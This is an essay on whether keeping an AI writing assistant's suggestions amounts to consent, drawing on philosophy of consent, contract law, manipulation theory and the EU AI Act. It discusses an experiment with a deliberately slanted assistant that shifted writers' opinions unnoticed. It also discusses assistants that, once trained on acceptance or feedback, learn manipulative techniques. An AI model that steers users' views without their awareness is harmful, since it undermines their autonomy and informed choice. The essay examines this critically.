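# User consent to AI-shaped writing and choices when the sense of authorship fails

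## What accepting, authoring and consenting each mean

AI writing assistants propose text while a person writes. In the most common design, which is standard in email clients and word processors, a continuation appears at the cursor when the writer pauses, and the writer presses one key to keep it. People also use chatbots for longer pieces of text, asking for a paragraph or a recommendation and copying the response. In both cases, people put their names to words and act on ideas that they did not produce.

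Research on how people use AI writing tools gives some grounds to doubt the usual view that a person who keeps a suggestion they could have rejected has made it their own. People often misjudge how much of a text came from them, and an assistant that favors one side of a question can change a writer's opinion without the writer noticing. Whether keeping a suggestion counts as consent also matters to developers, who can log what users accept and train later models to produce more of it. If it doesn't count, developers can't treat those logs as records of permission and ought to find out what they do record.

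### A 112-word essay

In the example used throughout, a writer opens a discussion page that looks like Reddit and starts typing a response to the question "Is social media good for society?" Whenever she stops for about two seconds, an assistant offers a continuation, which she can keep, change or ignore. After a little over three and a half minutes, she has a 112-word essay. She typed 84 of the words and accepted 28 from the assistant.

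Those figures are the medians that *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports for people who wrote with an assistant in an online experiment. The experimenters had set up the assistant to favour one side, and hers is critical of social media. The other details are invented. Suppose she meant to write about keeping in touch with friends abroad, but one of the sentences she accepted was about social media making teenagers lonely, and she followed it with two sentences of her own about a nephew.

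### Six terms

Acceptance is the recorded act of keeping a suggestion, whether by pressing a key, clicking, copying the text or leaving it unedited. Endorsement is the user's judgement that an output is right or expresses what she thinks. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked the assistant's stance but accepted a few suggestions to explore how the assistant worked, while already thinking about how to delete them. Another found a suggestion fine but turned it down, preferring to put the point in their own way.

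Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines the sense of agency as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. A review, *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, distinguishes the immediate feeling that accompanies a voluntary movement from the explicit judgement a person makes afterwards, which also draws on beliefs and context. A questionnaire at the end of a writing session measures the judgement. Both the feeling and the judgement differ somewhat from autonomy, which Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) define in *Vibe Interventions* as the experience that one's actions are volitional and self-endorsed.

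Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, where the worry is that people who feel less attached to a text will also feel less responsible for it. Ahmed and colleagues list three sources of the feeling: perceived control, intimate knowledge and how much of themselves people put into the object. The writer knows the nephew and the assistant doesn't, so two sentences about him may be enough to make the whole passage feel like hers, including the sentence she did not write.

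Ownership and agency can also occur separately. The writer might be quite sure she decided on every keystroke and still find that the sentence about lonely teenagers sounds like somebody else. Or she might feel hurried along by the suggestions and barely in control, yet see the finished essay as her own because the story in it is hers.

Declared authorship is whom a person publicly names as the author, whatever they feel. In the example, it is the username above the post. She would still be declaring herself the author if she put that username on an essay she had never read.

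Consent is a permission or authorisation that changes what other people may do, whereas the other five are facts about what somebody did, felt, judged or announced. Consent is valid only if certain conditions hold; in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, valid consent is consent that successfully waives a right. According to Dougherty's encyclopedia article *Consent* (2021), philosophers still dispute how informed, free and competent the person must be, whether consent requires outward behaviour or only a mental attitude, and what determines which actions the person permits. The dispute over attitudes and behaviour arises with a writing assistant because the developer's log records the user's keystroke, which is behaviour, but not the user's endorsement, which is an attitude.

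Consent can exist without any of the others. The writer may have consented to the site recording her session and then accepted none of the suggestions she saw. A press officer who releases a statement she thinks is mistaken authorises it without endorsing it. A person can also agree with every word of a draft without giving anyone permission to publish it.

### Two ways for authorship to go wrong

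A writer sometimes puts her name on an essay that doesn't feel like hers. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* that people mostly put their own names to machine-written postcards that they felt belonged to the AI. Similarly, the essay's writer would read over the line about lonely teenagers, think of it as the machine's, and post it as her own. She may have decent reasons. Politicians have long signed speeches that other people wrote. If there is a wrong here, it is between her and her readers, and she is in a position to know about it.

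The other problem occurs without any feeling that something is wrong. She regards the essay as hers and would say she was in charge throughout, but she has written largely about a subject the assistant raised. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control because they could always reject or edit suggestions, yet the suggestions gave some of them topics they had not had in mind. One denied being influenced because they had turned some suggestions down. That writer could choose among the ideas offered but had no say in which ideas were offered.

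These two cases are easy to confuse because both end with a person's name on text that is partly a machine's, but they need different remedies. An honest byline would correct the postcards, but honesty isn't enough when a writer believes the ideas were her own, because she will leave the assistant out of the byline in good faith.

Feeling in charge of borrowed ideas is also much harder to detect than signing text that doesn't feel like one's own. A researcher can detect the second by asking people whether the text feels like theirs and checking the byline. But a writer who feels in charge gives consistent answers, so the researcher needs outside evidence, such as a log of what the assistant displayed and essays by comparable people who wrote without it. The number of words she accepted is a poor guide, because she typed the sentences about her nephew herself and they are logged as hers. Even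 a suggestion she rejects can set her subject if she writes a rebuttal to it.

There may not be enough evidence to tell whether the assistant influenced a single essay. Comparing groups can show how much it influenced writers on average, but this writer might have thought of loneliness on her own a minute later, since it is a common complaint about social media.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, suggests why looking inward doesn't help much. Kong divides the sense of agency into three levels: originating and committing to a decision, controlling a bodily movement, and causing an effect in the world. The writer moved her finger as she intended, and pressing the key kept the sentence on the page, so her feeling of control was accurate at the levels of movement and effect. The assistant influenced her earlier, as she formed the intention to write about loneliness. Psychologists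 have rarely measured the sense of agency at that stage; in their standard experiments, people press a button and hear a tone.

Kong predicts that people who adopt an AI's suggestion will rate their authorship of the decision lower, even where measures of their control over the outcome hold steady. If so, asking people about authorship would reveal the problem. There is no data on this prediction yet, and there is some reason for caution, because the writer who denied being influenced was answering a direct question about it.

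### Four things to consent to

Consent is always consent to something, and the 28 words bring at least four candidates with them.

- Using the tool. The writer opened the editor and kept typing after the first suggestion appeared. That plausibly permits the software to read her draft and put text in front of her. It hardly shows that she welcomed each interruption; one of the interviewed writers typed fast on purpose to keep the suggestions away.
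- Issuing this text as her own. By posting the essay she lets the site publish it under her name and gives readers leave to hold her to it.
- Having her views changed. She may think worse of social media an hour later than she did when she sat down. Nothing in pressing a key to keep a sentence refers to that. The researchers told the interviewed writers about the assistant's slant only in a debriefing after the interview, though at least one of them had already spotted it from the suggestions.
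- Having her acceptance used for training. A training signal is any record of behaviour that developers use to tell a model which outputs to produce more often. Permission for this concerns the record of her keystrokes, whatever becomes of the essay, and the results turn up on other people's screens.

Not all of these obviously require permission. Newspaper columnists try to change their readers' minds without asking. But their readers know they are reading a column, while the writer in the example thought she was getting help with her sentences.

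Consent to using a writing tool may not extend to the text it produces. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook on biomedical ethics, Beauchamp and Childress discuss a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. The patient may trust the physician, and so may authorise the physician to go ahead, but has not autonomously authorised the procedure because they lack material information about it. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they read the first few suggestions in full but, as they came to trust the assistant, pressed the tab key to accept later ones before reading to the end. By the same reasoning, they may have authorised the assistant to help write the essay without authorising the particular sentences it supplied.

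### What autonomous authorisation takes

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what makes a yes count as consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) hold that a patient gives informed consent by autonomously authorising a professional to do something. The patient must act intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. On their analysis, a person who authorises something takes on responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to do it. A patient who merely goes along with the doctor's orders has assented but has not authorised anything.

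They limited the definition to medicine and research, so applying it to a writing assistant extends it. The extension is fairly natural because none of the three conditions refers to a medical setting.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish autonomous authorisation from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a nineteen-year-old decides after long thought to give her injured twin a kidney, in a state where the legal age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her authorisation is autonomous but has no legal effect. The reverse can happen with terms of service, where a click can have legal effect even if the user has understood nothing. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) warn that a test as undemanding as "the patient signed the form" leaves the term "informed consent" with no moral significance.

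The first condition, intention, requires that an act match the actor's own conception of what she is doing, and Beauchamp and Childress treat it as all or nothing. The writer meant to keep the sentence and post the essay, but her plan did not include a change in her opinion of social media, so the condition fails outright for her views. Side effects that a person foresees can still be part of her plan, even if they are unwelcome, so the case would be different if the writer had read a warning about the assistant's slant and carried on anyway.

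Understanding comes in degrees. She fully understood the 28 words but did not know that somebody had set the assistant to criticise social media. For Beauchamp and Faden, the material risks are those that a reasonable patient needs to understand in order to choose among the alternatives. The slant seems material by an equivalent test when the task is to state one's own opinion, though it would matter much less if she were describing a washing machine for sale. She has to know about the slant, but nobody has to tell her, just as a patient who is a physician can give informed consent without any disclosure.

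Absence of control is also a matter of degree, and some influences don't control at all. Nobody threatened the writer, and she could have deleted anything, but the assistant determined much of what she got to consider. Beauchamp and Faden require that the agreement must not be controlled by influences that "engineer the outcome". It is harder to settle whether a slanted series of suggestions does that to someone free to refuse each one than to settle what she intended or understood. Beauchamp and Childress add that the thresholds for understanding and for absence of control depend on the kind of decision, so a forum post may well require less understanding and less freedom from control than an operation does.

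Faden and Beauchamp write that, as long as the patient authorises a proposal autonomously, it is "a matter of indifference where or how the proposal being authorized ...". An operation the surgeon suggested is no less the patient's choice. If the same is true of writing, the fact that 28 words came from an assistant does not by itself show whether the user consented to them. The comparison may not hold completely, because a patient who signs a consent form doesn't claim to have devised the operation, whereas readers of an opinion tend to assume that the person giving it came up with it.

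Three views of the writer's consent differ over these conditions. On the acceptance view, she consented to the sentence about lonely teenagers by knowingly keeping it when she was free to refuse it, whoever thought of it. On the unnoticed-influence view, she did not consent, because an influence she was unaware of had shaped what she was agreeing to. The reflective-endorsement view draws on philosophers such as Gerald Dworkin, who understand autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and accept or try to change them. On this view, whether she consented depends on whether she would still stand by the sentence once she knew how it came to be there.

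## The view that accepting a suggestion is consenting to it

On the acceptance view, the writer consented to the sentence about lonely teenagers by keeping it and then posting it. The view holds only if consent is an act. If consent is a state of mind, the keystroke and the post are only evidence of it, and that evidence can be misleading. Philosophers have argued for three decades about which it is, mostly in the context of sex and surgery, where a mistake does far more harm than it would on a discussion page.

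### An act or a state of mind

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, holds that consent requires a particular state of mind and no observable conduct, although youth, insanity or duress can deprive that state of its moral force. She thinks someone who consents intends the other person's act. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agrees that consent is mental but doubts that anyone can intend what somebody else does. People who give permission are often relieved when it isn't used. He thinks they intend only to give up their moral objection. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) explains that, on either version, saying yes tells the other person about a permission that already exists rather than creating it.

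Tom Dougherty defended the opposite position in "Yes Means Yes" (2015). In *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (2019), he restates his view that valid consent always requires public behaviour, which must be communication when the stakes are high. His main argument compares consenting with promising. A promise creates a duty and consent removes one, and nobody can make a promise by silently deciding to. *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016), a blog post about the article, quotes his example of Paula and Tim, who agree that Tim may use Paula's car while she is away and that he will water her plants. It would be odd if Tim had to say something to be bound, while Paula could lend him the car just by thinking it. Both arrangements are useful because each person knows that the other's duties have changed and can plan accordingly.

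Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) reply in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that Dougherty is right about promises but wrong about consent. In one of their cases, Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. They think the case counts against Dougherty because Jane was willing to have Jim there, even though nobody had told him so. Dougherty answers that Jane did act publicly when she spoke to Ken. He also doubts that more cases will help, because philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about the same cases.

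The acceptance view needs the act to be sufficient for consent. Even if Dougherty is right, the act is only necessary. He thinks the person must also intend to consent, and a log can't show that intention.

The best argument that acceptance can be enough for consent comes from Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*. She imagines a world without consent, in which an operation wrongs the patient unless the patient really wants it. Arnold asks Beth, a conscientious surgeon, to operate. If he is insincere, or mistaken about what he wants, she will seriously wrong him by operating. She might reasonably refuse, and then Arnold can't get an operation he would have been glad of. Consent solves the problem by letting Arnold take that risk on himself. But if consent were a hidden state of mind, Beth would still face the same risk, because Arnold could sign the form without being in that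 state. So communicating consent must ordinarily be enough, even when the person didn't mean to give it.

Bolinger attaches conditions to this. People in the community must generally know that the behaviour signals consent, and anyone must be able to avoid it without undue burden. The person must not have cancelled the signal, and the recipient must not have evidence that undermines it. If you tell your flatmate they can borrow your car this weekend, you can't complain when they take it, even if you weren't thinking about what you said. It should be harder to consent by accident when a mistake would do more harm.

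### What pressing the key signals

On the mental-state account, pressing "accept" is only evidence of consent, and sometimes poor evidence. The interviewed writer who kept suggestions only to explore the assistant did not consent to anything about the text, though the log would look the same as anyone else's. Someone who likes a suggestion and types it out by hand has decided in its favour, but the log may show no acceptance.

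On Bolinger's account, it matters what people generally take pressing the key to mean. Users know that it puts the words into the draft. I doubt that anyone takes it to mean "I stand by this", since writers cut many sentences from their drafts. Posting under one's username does mean roughly that. The acceptance view is therefore stronger if it rests on the post rather than the keystroke, which is a difficulty for a developer who has no record of what happens after the keystroke.

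With the post included, the argument runs like this:

1. The writer could have refused the sentence by typing past it.
2. Having kept it, she could have edited or deleted it.
3. She saw the words before she issued them.
4. She issued them under her own name.

So she consented to issuing them, whoever thought of them and however they felt to her.

The first two steps show that avoiding the signal took her almost no effort, and the writers in the interviews made much the same point when they said they could always take a suggestion back. The third ties her act to these particular words. The fourth is the public act that the site and her readers can rely on. The steps also rule out some designs, such as an email program that inserts a closing paragraph by default and counts it as accepted unless the user removes it. Leaving something alone is often too ambiguous to be consent, as Dougherty says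 of people who merely fail to protest, and a user in a hurry might never have looked at the paragraph.

### Speeches and form letters

The usual terms for describing someone who speaks another person's words come from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who divides the speaker into three roles in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator produces the utterance, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. When a politician reads a speechwriter's text aloud, the politician is the animator and the principal, and the speechwriter is the author.

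In her study of the profession, *The life of a political speech(writer)*, Mapes (2023) found that political speechwriters do call the official they write for "the principal". She also passes on a friend's story about Ted Sorensen, who wrote speeches for President Kennedy. When someone in an audience asked Sorensen whether he had written the line that begins "Ask not what your country can do for you", he hesitated and answered, "Ask not."

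Kennedy was committed to the line whether or not he felt he had written it, because commitment comes from being the principal rather than from writing the words. Similarly, in law, President Biden gave the 2023 executive order on AI its force by signing it, although *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that he is unlikely to have been its author except in a very general sense. On the acceptance view, the people who signed machine-written postcards that didn't feel like theirs were in the same position, though they might not deserve credit for the prose. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that someone who writes with an AI is open to blame if things go wrong but does not earn matching praise if they go well. That is roughly what one would expect for a principal who is not the author.

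Templates are a simpler case. Someone who signs a charity's ready-made letter to her member of parliament has sent that letter, even if she changed only the name at the top.

Politicians often have far more control over a text than someone accepting a suggestion with a keystroke. A former governor's speechwriter, writing for Public Words, recalls that the governor sent back his first political speech 11 times and got the right tone only in the twelfth draft. Few people revise an autocomplete suggestion that much. But the acceptance view requires only that the user could have revised the text. A governor who reads out a first draft unchanged has still given the speech.

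The comparison with speechwriting is weaker for readers. Audiences know that presidents have speechwriters, but *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, points out that generative AI separates the author from the animator in ordinary settings where everyone assumes they are the same person. Świątczak-Wasilewska, in *The ethics of speechwriting*, cites Knapp and Hulbert's charge that even ordinary speechwriting can create "a false impression of a communicator's knowledge, competence, or qualifications". That complaint is made on behalf of the audience, however, and the writer could hardly answer it by saying that she never consented to posting the words.

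### Contracts nobody reads

The third step, seeing the words, is the weakest, because some of the interviewed writers accepted suggestions they had only half read. Contract law has long dealt with people who sign what they haven't read.

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, gave the best-known answer in 1960. He wrote of the standard clauses on a seller's form that "so far as concerns the specific, there is no assent at all". The buyer assents to the broad type of transaction and to the few "dickered" terms, which are those the parties bargained over, such as the price. The buyer also gives a "blanket assent" to any other terms on the form that aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't gut the dickered terms.

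Hillman and Rachlinski write in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002) that American courts mostly follow him, and they argue that the same approach should govern online contracts. Courts enforce unread terms unless a business goes too far. In one line of insurance cases, burglary policies required, in fine print, visible marks of forced entry on the outside of the building. Customers who were burgled without such marks could still recover, because the clause defeated policyholders' reasonable expectations. Another rule, from an influential restatement of American contract law, drops a term if the business has reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed had he known about it.

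Applied to writing, this would be a limited kind of consent. A writer who accepts half-read suggestions has chosen a subject and a position, and gives blanket assent to any ordinary way of finishing the sentence. If she set out to defend social media and an unread clause turned her post into an attack on it, that clause would fall outside her assent, much as the forced-entry clause did.

In one way she has less excuse than the shopper, because her essay is short and she can change every word of it. Hillman and Rachlinski explain that shoppers skip the form partly because they would gain little by reading it, since it is long and hard to follow and the person at the counter has no authority to change it.

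Margaret Jane Radin, who wrote *Boilerplate*, thinks courts have stretched Llewellyn's idea too far. Ben-Shahar, reviewing the book in *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, takes her to deny that fine print involves any agreement at all, "not even 'blanket assent'". Her own statement in *Of Priors and Disconnects*, a reply to another reviewer, is more guarded. She places contracts on a continuum. Courts justify enforcing them by saying that the parties agreed, but some mass-market terms, such as those that remove every practical means of redress, are too far from agreement for that to be believable. She also doubts that such terms leave the bargain unchanged, as Llewellyn required. If a nursing home's form says that nobody can sue it for carelessness, the home has less reason to be careful, and the care may be worse than the customer thought she was buying.

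The reviewer, Michelle Boardman, had written that an adult agrees to a trade if she prefers it to not trading, nobody has coerced or deceived her, and she makes the trade. The acceptance view treats suggestions in much the same way. Radin replies that an observer can't normally see whether there was coercion or deception. Someone who hands a wallet to a robber has also made a real, observable choice. Similarly, the record of a kept sentence would look the same whether the assistant was neutral or somebody had set it up to criticise social media.

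### Choosing from what the assistant shows

The main objection to the acceptance view is that although the writer could turn down any suggestion, she had no say in what the assistant suggested. If every continuation it offers is critical of social media, refusing some of them leaves her with fewer critical sentences, but she gets a favourable one only if she writes it herself.

A defender of the view can reply that all advisers and editors select what they present. The governor saw only the drafts that his speechwriter sent him, and a surgeon recommends one or two operations out of many. If such selection ruled out consent, hardly anyone would consent to anything. The writer was also better off than most people who take advice, since she could ignore the assistant and keep typing, and she did so for most of the essay.

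I think this is a good reply to the complaint about selection itself, but it doesn't go far enough when the assistant has a hidden slant. Pro Rhetoric's *The Speechwriter’s Code of Ethics* requires speechwriters to tell clients about potential conflicts of interest before they take an assignment. A governor who knows that his speechwriter also works for a tobacco company can read the paragraph on cigarette taxes with that in mind, but nobody warned the writer about the assistant's slant.

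Bolinger's argument doesn't settle the matter either, because she sets aside cases in which a person lacks crucial information. She does discuss Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this counts as a bid. The auctioneer may put her down as a bidder unless he can tell that she doesn't understand. Unlike Adele, the writer knows what the act of posting an essay means, and is more like a bidder who understands the rules but doesn't know that the auctioneer has kept half the lots out of the room.

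### What the act covers

Posting the text is one of the things the writer might have consented to, and the acceptance view handles it well. Posting is a public act that everyone on the site understands, and she can easily avoid it. The site and its readers can rely on it without guessing at her state of mind.

Training is different, because people don't generally understand the accept key as permission to train a model. Avoiding the signal would also be burdensome by Bolinger's measure, which counts what a person would have to give up over a lifetime of avoiding it. Here, that means never accepting a suggestion from any assistant that learns from its users. If the developer has permission at all, it is probably somewhere in the terms of service, where Radin's criticism fully applies. She cites a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), which found that only one or two in every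 thousand online software shoppers opened the licence agreement. A developer who knows this has poor grounds for treating the unread terms as a clear signal. The acceptance view does suggest asking for permission through a separate, plainly labelled switch that stays off until the user turns it on.

The view is harder to apply to a change in her opinions, because the four steps don't fit it. The assistant never displays the new opinion for her to keep or delete. Refusing a suggestion may not protect her either, since she has to read it to refuse it. When she posts the essay, she announces an opinion but doesn't give anyone permission to have changed it. She could have given that permission by, for instance, asking the assistant for the best case against social media, but she did nothing like that.

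## The view that unnoticed influence defeats consent

Two hypothetical writers post the same essay about social media, each with the same 28 words from the same assistant. One had read a notice at the top of the page that the assistant argues against social media, while the other had seen no notice. Both accepted the assistant's words at the same moments, so their logs look alike.

On the unnoticed-influence view, only the writer who read the notice consented. She could discount the suggestions, look for the other side of the question or turn the assistant off. The second writer could refuse any sentence she disliked, but she couldn't refuse the slant because nobody had told her about it. Consent matters because people can withhold it, and they can't withhold permission for something they don't know about. The second writer's keystrokes therefore can't count as permission to steer her opinion.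 It is doubtful that they count even as consent to the sentence about lonely teenagers, since the steering may be why she wanted to keep it.

### Hidden influence

The idea owes much to work on online manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that the deepest harm of such manipulation is to people's autonomy. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover by trying to work out what was affecting her.

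On this view, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion. A car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late persuades them if she argues that they will earn more commission or offers them overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens to sack anyone who goes home. In each case the staff know what she is doing and can explain afterwards why they stayed. Manipulated people can't, because they don't know that somebody else's purposes influenced their decision, and so they have lost part of the authorship of what they did.

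In one of their cases, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. This isn't manipulation, because he can see what they are trying to do and argue with himself about it. In another, friends who know he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated him, even though he agrees he shouldn't have been drinking. By the same reasoning, whether social media really makes teenagers lonely doesn't affect the writer's case.

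The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what must be disclosed. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. The three philosophers answer that people get by on reliable assumptions. Smokers correctly assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking.

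This answer fits the case of the writing assistant well. Writers plausibly assume that autocomplete predicts what they would have written next, but the experimenters had deliberately made that assumption false.

Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if somebody means it to be hidden. An assistant may also lean to one side because of the text it was trained on, without anyone intending it. Its users would know no more about the slant than the writer did, but by this definition nobody has manipulated them.

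### Careless influence

Klenk (2022) argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows the case of Janice, whose father doesn't want her to visit New York and keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though his tactics are obvious. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, who works in online marketing and knows exactly why she sees more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She tries to ignore them but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

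Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that such people either couldn't resist, in which case somebody coerced them, or could have resisted and gave in for bad reasons. Neither description fits Janice very well. Her father didn't force her, and saying he persuaded her leaves out what was wrong with his method.

Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. This seems to place responsibility wrongly on the target, and it encourages governments to educate the public rather than regulate the manipulators. At least one writer interviewed after the social media experiment had noticed the slant. On the hidden-influence account, the assistant manipulated other writers but not that one, although it worked the same way for all of them.

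The objection is a good one about manipulation, which is something the influencer does, but it is much weaker against the view that unnoticed influence defeats consent. Consent depends partly on what people know, so the writer who spotted the slant may have consented when the others didn't.

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. Janice's father would have used guilt whether or not she learned anything about New York from it. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness. He later preferred "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones.

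This account better fits an assistant that nobody designed to persuade. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to produce whatever suggestions people are most likely to keep. Some suggestions will contain good reasons, as the sentence about teenagers perhaps does, but the training would have favoured them just as much without those reasons. That counts as indifference even if nobody hides anything. Klenk also leaves open whether the manipulator is the firm or the software, which sometimes operates autonomously.

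However, Klenk's definition doesn't obviously cover the change in the writer's opinion of social media. The developer in this example aims only for people to keep the suggestion, and the change in opinion is a by-product. Klenk also says that he has defined manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents manage small children. His account can therefore show that a developer was indifferent to users' reasons without showing that any particular user failed to consent.

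### When missing information matters

People often consent to things without knowing everything about them. A patient can agree to a leg operation without knowing where the surgeon trained, but needs to know which leg the surgeon will operate on. Philosophers have debated which facts a person must know in order to consent, mostly by discussing people who lie to get someone to have sex with them.

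In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Tom Dougherty argues that deception invalidates consent to sex whenever it conceals a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led the person to refuse, even if other people would think the fact trivial. He therefore rejects the widely held view that misleading a sexual partner about one's hair colour, job or romantic intentions is only a minor wrong. *Not What I Agreed To* sets out four cases, running from deception about someone's identity or a condom to deception about interests and tastes. On Dougherty's view, nobody in the four cases has validly consented, though many people would call the last two bad behaviour within a consensual encounter.

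Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, points out with some alarm that Dougherty's reasoning isn't limited to sex, since small deceptions smooth so much of social life. Suppose a neighbour lends you a ladder after you falsely praise his garden, and he would have refused if you had been honest. On Dougherty's principle, you have taken the ladder without his consent.

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) agree with Dougherty that lying to get sex is seriously wrong but reject his explanation. They think he conflates a requirement about what the consenting person understands with one about what the other party discloses. In their view, deception invalidates consent by breaching the disclosure requirement. Someone who lies about the arrangement, or withholds information they owe, takes illegitimate control of the decision. A mistake for which nobody is responsible involves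 no such control, as when a neighbour lends you his ladder because he has confused you with somebody else and you had no reason to suspect it.

The two accounts treat a slanted assistant differently. Dougherty's test depends on whether the writer would have refused if she had known about the slant. She might have kept the sentence because she thought it was true, while another writer with the same log would have deleted everything the assistant wrote. A developer can't tell these users apart. The test also requires deception. Presenting a slanted assistant as ordinary writing help probably qualifies if the provider knows about the slant, but a provider who doesn't know isn't deceiving anyone.

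On Bromwich and Millum's account, what matters is what the provider owed her, and that doesn't vary with her private reactions. The experimenters knew about the slant and didn't disclose it until the debriefing. They may have had good scientific reasons, but those reasons don't mean that she gave permission to be influenced by typing. A company that secretly took money to favour an advertiser's products would have no such excuse.

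The difficult case is a developer that never checked whether its assistant favors one side, because it has withheld nothing it knew. But checking is fairly easy. The developer can give the assistant the opening lines of many essays on disputed questions and count which side the continuations take. If people use the product to write about politics or health, it is reasonable to expect the developer to do this and tell them what it finds. Not checking would then count against the developer in much the same way as withholding the results.

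This account is more useful to developers because they can find out what they disclosed, whereas Dougherty's principle would require them to know what each user would have refused.

### Easy to notice and easy to resist

Neither account requires people to notice every influence as it happens, and a test from the bioethicist Yashar Saghai explains why. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) discusses nudges, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, which work mainly through quick, automatic thinking. He argues that a nudge can preserve freedom of choice if it leaves people's options in place and is "substantially noncontrolling". In his reply to critics (Saghai, 2013), he counts an influence as substantially noncontrolling if the person can easily resist it.

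To resist easily, people need to be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it prompts, and nothing in their circumstances should make either hard. The test is whether they could do both without much effort, even if they don't. For example, a shopper who never thinks about the fruit can still pass it by.

A single suggestion easily passes the test because the writer can see the words, knows that software put them there, and can ignore them and keep typing.

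To notice the slant, she would have to remember what the assistant had offered so far, including the suggestions she ignored, and compare that with what a neutral assistant might have offered. On a lenient reading of Saghai's first requirement, it is enough that she can tell the software is influencing her in some way. But she could know that without knowing which way to correct. Working out the direction is possible, but probably not easy while she is busy composing an answer.

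Resisting the influence is also harder for a writer because declining a suggestion doesn't undo having read it. It is harder still if, like some of the interviewed writers, she has come to trust the assistant and reads its suggestions less carefully.

So the assistant's sentences pass the test, but its slant probably fails. That supports judging her consent to each separately, because she could easily have avoided posting the sentence but could not easily have avoided having her attention turned to the harms of social media. Experiments on opinion shifts are relevant to how often writers notice such a slant.

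Saghai's test also suggests that the view's name is slightly misleading. An unnoticed influence does not defeat a person's consent if she could easily have noticed it. She can even agree in advance to an influence she won't notice, for example by signing up for a language course that openly uses subliminal cues.

### The ban in European law

That last example comes from *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), which treat the course as acceptable if it is transparent and users can freely decide whether to take part. The guidelines interpret Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain practices.

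Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to that person or to others.

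The Commission reads this broadly in some respects. Distortion can include an effect on how people form opinions, and nobody has to intend it. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because human feedback rewarded them. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, since the ban also covers techniques people are aware of but can't resist. The law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues on this point. However, the guidelines exempt incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

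Ordinary autocomplete almost certainly falls outside the ban, because its suggestions are visible and helping someone finish a sentence isn't manipulative in itself. The case is less clear when the suggestions have a hidden slant. The guidelines list "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content, as an example of a subliminal technique, and a lawyer could argue that a one-sided assistant does this. The argument would still fail in the writer's case, because the Commission has in mind serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, and a lower opinion of social media doesn't qualify. An assistant that steered people towards self-harm or a fraudulent investment could well be illegal. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so large, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide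 turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. In June 2026, members of the European Parliament approved measures to simplify compliance while keeping the law's main provisions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). They also approved a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

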